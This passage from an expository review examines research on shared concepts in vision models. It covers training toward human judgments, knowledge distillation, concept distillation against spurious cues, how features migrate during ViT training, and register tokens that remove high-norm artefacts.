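All four video models shared object-tracking concepts, among others. But the researchers chose concepts for the benchmark by their overlap with human outlines, again regardless of whether the models shared them.

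### Training models towards human judgments

A more direct way to use shared concepts would be to train a model to have more of them. The closest evidence comes from a method that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They first adjusted a teacher model so that its similarities between images agreed better with human judgments, then trained other models to imitate it. Mahner and colleagues compared nine of the resulting models with their original versions:

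| Average over nine models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | 0.203 | 0.258 |
| Human odd-one-out choices predicted correctly | 48.0% | 57.9% |
| Correlation of predicted and actual activity in macaque IT cortex | 0.352 | 0.404 |

Universality rose in eight of the nine models, by an average of 0.055 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.100). Training can therefore raise universality, but this does not mean that raising universality improves a model. The models were trained to match human judgments, so their predictions of human choices might have improved even if universality had stayed the same. The comparison also includes no test of accuracy or robustness on a practical task, and universality had no clear relationship with ImageNet accuracy across the larger collection of models.

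Even the rise in universality may not come from the human judgments, because imitating any capable teacher could make a model more like other models. Training the nine models to imitate the unadjusted teacher would separate the two effects.

Mahner and colleagues suggest universality as a possible training target, but they leave open whether rewarding shared dimensions during training (*universality-based regularization*) would improve vision models. A fair test would compare this method with ordinary training and with rewarding resemblance to a single other model, using the same data and computing budget. It should also check whether the method suppresses useful model-specific concepts, such as DINOv2's concepts for perspective and depth.

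### Does matching outputs already transfer concepts?

In *knowledge distillation*, a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's outputs. These contain more information than a label because they also show which wrong classes the teacher scores highly. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026), a student 21.6 times smaller than its teacher was only 2.76 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The study separates the effect of matching the teacher's predictions from the added effect of matching its internal patterns. Studies of concept transfer should likewise separate the effect of matching predictions from the added effect of matching concepts.

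Matching outputs can make models more alike internally, even without a loss term for concepts. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared 20 ResNet-18 students, 20 ResNet-18s trained without a teacher and 20 ResNet-152 teachers, all on CIFAR-100. They reduced each model's final activations to their 50 main directions of variation and grouped correlated directions from different models into common features.

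The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the models trained without a teacher shared 96. The students also used about 60 features per image, close to the teachers' 59, while the models trained without a teacher used 71.

Kang and Kim attribute the students' better performance to this alignment. But a teacher's outputs could improve accuracy and increase feature sharing without one causing the other. To test whether the alignment itself helps, researchers would have to vary how many features the models share while keeping the output targets the same.

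Kang and Kim's own training method replaces the teacher with a running record of which classes the model confuses, and transfers no features. It outperformed two existing teacher-free methods by 1.2%. Some of the benefit of distillation may therefore come from information about which classes resemble each other, which a model can partly learn from its own mistakes.

### Concept distillation

Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, put a teacher's version of a concept directly into a student's training objective. Their main aim was to stop models from relying on misleading cues. In ColorMNIST, for example, every handwritten digit has its own colour in the training images, and the test images reverse the colours. An ordinary network learns the colours instead of the shapes and labels only 0.1% of the test images correctly. The method corrects this in four steps:

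1. Collect 50 to 150 images with and without the concept, such as patches of colour and random shapes.
2. Train a small network to translate the teacher's activations for these images into the student's activation space. The teacher is DINO.
3. Find the concept's direction among the translated activations, as in TCAV.
4. Continue training the student with an extra loss that penalizes reliance on this direction.

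The new training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\bigl|\cos(g,v)\bigr|$$

where *v* is the concept's direction and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The vector *g* is the direction in which a small change to the activation would most quickly increase its distance from typical activations of its class. If *g* and *v* are at right angles, a small change in colour does not affect how typical the activation is. Replacing the penalty with 1 − |cos(*g*, *v*)| would make the student rely on the concept more.

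Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. One of them, BFFHQ, is used for gender classification. Its training photographs show young women and old men, while its test photographs show old women and young men.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | No concept loss | Concept from the student itself | Concept from DINO | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Colour | 0.1% | 27.0% | 41.8% | 31.0% |
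| TextureMNIST | Texture | 11.2% | 38.7% | 48.8% | 11.4% |
| DecoyMNIST | Grey patches | 52.8% | 87.5% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| BFFHQ | Age | 56.9% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% |

The teacher improved accuracy on all four datasets, including by 15 percentage points on ColorMNIST. The paper's breakdown of the method's components suggests a larger gain, from 27.0% to 50.9%, but the 50.9% also reflects the effect of another loss term unrelated to the teacher. On DecoyMNIST, the method did no better than its competitors. On BFFHQ, its 1.7-point lead was smaller than the variation between runs of the competing method.

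The benefit also depends on the teacher. In another experiment on ColorMNIST, Gupta and colleagues replaced the DINO teacher with small networks trained on digits with different degrees of colour bias. A teacher trained on 5% biased images raised the student's accuracy to 40.5%, from 27.0% without a teacher. When 90% or 100% of the teacher's training images were biased, the student's accuracy fell to about 23%. A teacher trained only on grey digits gave 23.6%. A teacher therefore helps only if it represents the concept and can separate it from the cues that usually accompany it.

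One experiment, on splitting a photograph into surface colours and lighting effects, controlled for additional training. Training an existing network for longer without the concept loss increased its error on surface colours from 0.066 to 0.080, while training it with the concept loss reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.052. The error on lighting was 0.027 both before and after training with the concept loss.

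The experiments don't include a penalty on a random direction, which would show how much the choice of concept matters. The evidence that students stopped using the cue is also ambiguous. On ColorMNIST, the TCAV score for colour fell from 0.52 to 0.21, which Gupta and colleagues interpret as lower sensitivity. But as Kim and colleagues originally defined the score, 0.5 is roughly neutral, and 0.21 would mean that colour lowers the output for most images.

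The concept directions may themselves be wrong. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier to detect a concept such as "horse" from a ResNet50's activations. They then trained a second classifier to detect the first one's false positives, which were images without horses that it had classified as horses. Although their training images did not contain the real concept, these second classifiers detected it with an average accuracy of 74% across 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers.

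Gupta and colleagues accept any direction whose classifier is more than 70% accurate, so a direction that represents only a concept's usual surroundings could pass. This matters less for patches of pure colour than for a concept like age. For training, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' results suggest checking both the classifier's accuracy and whether the direction responds to the right part of an image.

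ColorMNIST also illustrates why two models sharing a concept is a poor reason to strengthen it. DINO and the biased student both represented colour, but the student improved when it learned to rely on colour less.

### When concepts form during training

Strengthening or weakening a concept also requires deciding when and in which layer to do it. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed concepts in a small supervised ViT through 300 *epochs* (passes over the training data). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 960 concepts on the class token for many combinations of layer and epoch, then looked for concepts that responded similarly to the same images.

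For many concepts, the layer where they were easiest to detect changed during training. Most of this movement happened early in training and towards earlier layers, with average shifts of up to about 2.5 layers. At any point, at most 4% of concepts moved deeper by more than one layer. Concepts in the deeper layers stabilized first. In the sample that the researchers labelled, the share of concepts specific to a single ImageNet class rose from 8% after the first epoch to 33% at the end of training.

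If deep layers settle early in training, freezing them partway through could save computation. A concept loss might work better if applied before the concepts settle, and the best layer to apply it to could change during training. Järve and colleagues did not test these ideas, and they leave self-supervised training and repeated runs with several random seeds to future work.

Some of the apparent change may also come from the instability of sparse autoencoders. The dictionary has 960 concepts, too few for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to have its own, so the share of class-specific concepts is partly a result of the dictionary's size.

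### Register tokens

A pattern seen in several models has already led to a change in architecture, but researchers found the pattern without a concept dictionary. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, started from the observation that LOST, which finds objects without labels, worked well with DINO's activations but poorly with those of its successor, DINOv2. Maps of the class token's attention showed bright spots in empty background areas in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the supervised model DeiT-III, but not in DINO.

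A *token* is one of the vectors that a transformer processes, usually one per image patch. In DINOv2, the tokens at the bright spots made up about 2% of all tokens and had a norm, or length, about ten times that of the others. They mostly appeared where a patch closely resembled its neighbours.

Linear classifiers recovered a patch's position from 22.8% of the high-norm tokens and 41.7% of the normal ones. But on a dataset of aircraft, they identified the type of aircraft from a single high-norm token in 79.1% of cases, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models discard information about uninformative patches and reuse those patches' tokens to store information about the whole image.

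They therefore added a few learned tokens, called *registers*, to the input sequence and discarded them at the end. They predicted that if the models needed storage space, they would use the registers instead of the patch tokens. All three models were trained with and without registers, and adding registers eliminated the high-norm patch tokens in each, which confirmed the prediction. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation.

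| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Scene segmentation score | Depth error | Objects found by LOST (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The large gains are in object discovery, where the problem first appeared, but OpenCLIP did slightly worse even on that task. DINOv2 with registers also remained below the 61.9 previously reported for DINO. Still, this is stronger evidence for a design change than any of the concept-based experiments above, because the researchers predicted a specific internal effect, tested it across three kinds of training and measured the benefit against otherwise identical models.

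The discovery depended on comparing models, since DINO's clean maps showed that the spots were not inevitable. Attention maps and token norms were enough for that comparison. The experiment therefore supports looking for patterns across models, but it provides little evidence about whether shared concept dictionaries help with design.

Later work has revised parts of the explanation. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that registers remove the artefacts from DINOv2's attention maps. But they found bright spots in attention maps where the tokens had normal norms. They also found high-norm tokens in several small models, whereas Darcet and colleagues had found them in only the three largest sizes of DINOv2.

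High-norm tokens had different roles in transformers that process images at several scales or within local windows. In PVT, for example, they preserved the patch's position perfectly instead of losing it.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also compared the ImageNet accuracy of published DINOv2 models with and without registers. Registers raised accuracy slightly at every size, by 0.50 percentage points for the Small model, 0.38 for Base, 0.68 for Large and 0.39 for Giant. The Small and Base models gained about as much as the larger ones, even though they had no clear high-norm artefacts without registers. Removing artefacts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement in accuracy.

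*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to the neurons that create them and edits those neurons' activations in an already trained model. This imitates the effect of registers without retraining, so existing models may not need a new architecture.
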